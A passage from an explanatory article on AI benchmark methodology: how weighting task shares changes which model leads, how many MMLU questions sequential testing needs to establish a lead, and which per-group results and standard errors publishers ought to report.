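Hait's targets were much closer together, since doubling the weight of 23 subjects raises their share only from 40% to 57.5%. This could have caused a change of at most 5.4 points, which is less than the 9.8-point lead. The actual change was even smaller because the leader's advantage in the scientific subjects was similar to its advantage elsewhere. Model A, by contrast, is much better than model B at coding and much worse at writing, and those are the tasks whose shares differ between the publisher's mix and the benchmark's.

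Hait deliberately chose close targets and says that they aren't evidence about severe shifts in use, so the study doesn't show that weights rarely matter. Before collecting exact shares, an evaluator can use the formula above to check whether weights could matter for a particular comparison.

### What broader claims cost

Hait also used the MMLU results to estimate how many questions an evaluator would need to show that the leader is better than the runner-up. In his simulations, the evaluator gives both models the same questions, checks the evidence after every few, and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

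Such checks need confidence intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator looks. In one simulation with two equally good models, an evaluator who checked an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, and stopped at the first apparent lead for one of them, wrongly declared it the winner 16% of the time. With a single check, the error rate would have been 2.5%.

| What the evaluator wants to establish | Median number of questions |
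|---|---|
| The leader is ahead for one chosen target | 185–205 |
| It is ahead for all three targets and every mix of them | 285 |
| The size of its lead for each of the three targets | 445 |
| The leader is ahead for one chosen target, with a valid interval for its lead or deficit in each of the 57 subjects as well | More than 23,000 |

Covering the whole set of targets required only about 80 to 100 more questions than covering one. The figures of 285 and 445 are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated evaluator used the full results to choose which subjects to sample, and a real evaluator wouldn't have them.

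The number in the last row is so large because each subject needs its own very strict interval, and the method adds up the 57 margins of error instead of letting errors in different subjects cancel out. Hait warns that other methods would reduce the number if the evaluator only cares about the overall lead. The larger number lets the evaluator choose any target after seeing the data, with an interval for each subject that is guaranteed to be valid. An evaluator who can name a few plausible targets in advance should do so.

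### What to publish

Most readers don't need that guarantee to reweight a score for themselves. They need the results for each group, which cost the evaluator nothing extra once the items are graded. The publisher could print this:

| Task group | Items | Share of requests | Plausible range | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 20% | 0–40% | 90% | 70% |
| Maths | 300 | 10% | 5–20% | 80% | 70% |
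| Writing | 200 | 70% | 55–80% | 60% | 80% |
| Weighted score | 1,000 | | | 68% | 77% |
| Range across plausible shares | | | | 64–73% | 75.5–78% |

A software company could weight the group results in this table by its own shares of use and find that model A suits it better. To let the company judge how precise that result is, the publisher should also report the standard error of the difference between the models in each group. The numbers of items are enough to calculate a standard error for each model's score, but not for the difference, which depends on how often the models succeed on the same items.

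The two ranges in the last row don't overlap, but the range of the lead, 2.5 to 14 points, is a better test of whether the order is safe. Model A's highest score and model B's lowest may occur with different mixes, so one model can lead under every mix even when the ranges overlap. The publisher needs to make clear that the range of the lead covers uncertainty about the shares and not sampling error.

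Readers also need to know which product, users and dates the shares came from, whether each request or each person counts equally, and who or what sorted the requests into groups. A business that considers its mix of requests confidential can publish the group results and the crossing point (47.5% for writing when maths is 10%) without the shares.

If a publisher reports results only by task, readers can't weight them by language or length. Publishing each model's grade on every item, along with the item's characteristics, lets readers weight by any of those characteristics. The text of the items can stay private, which matters because published items could end up in the training data of future models.
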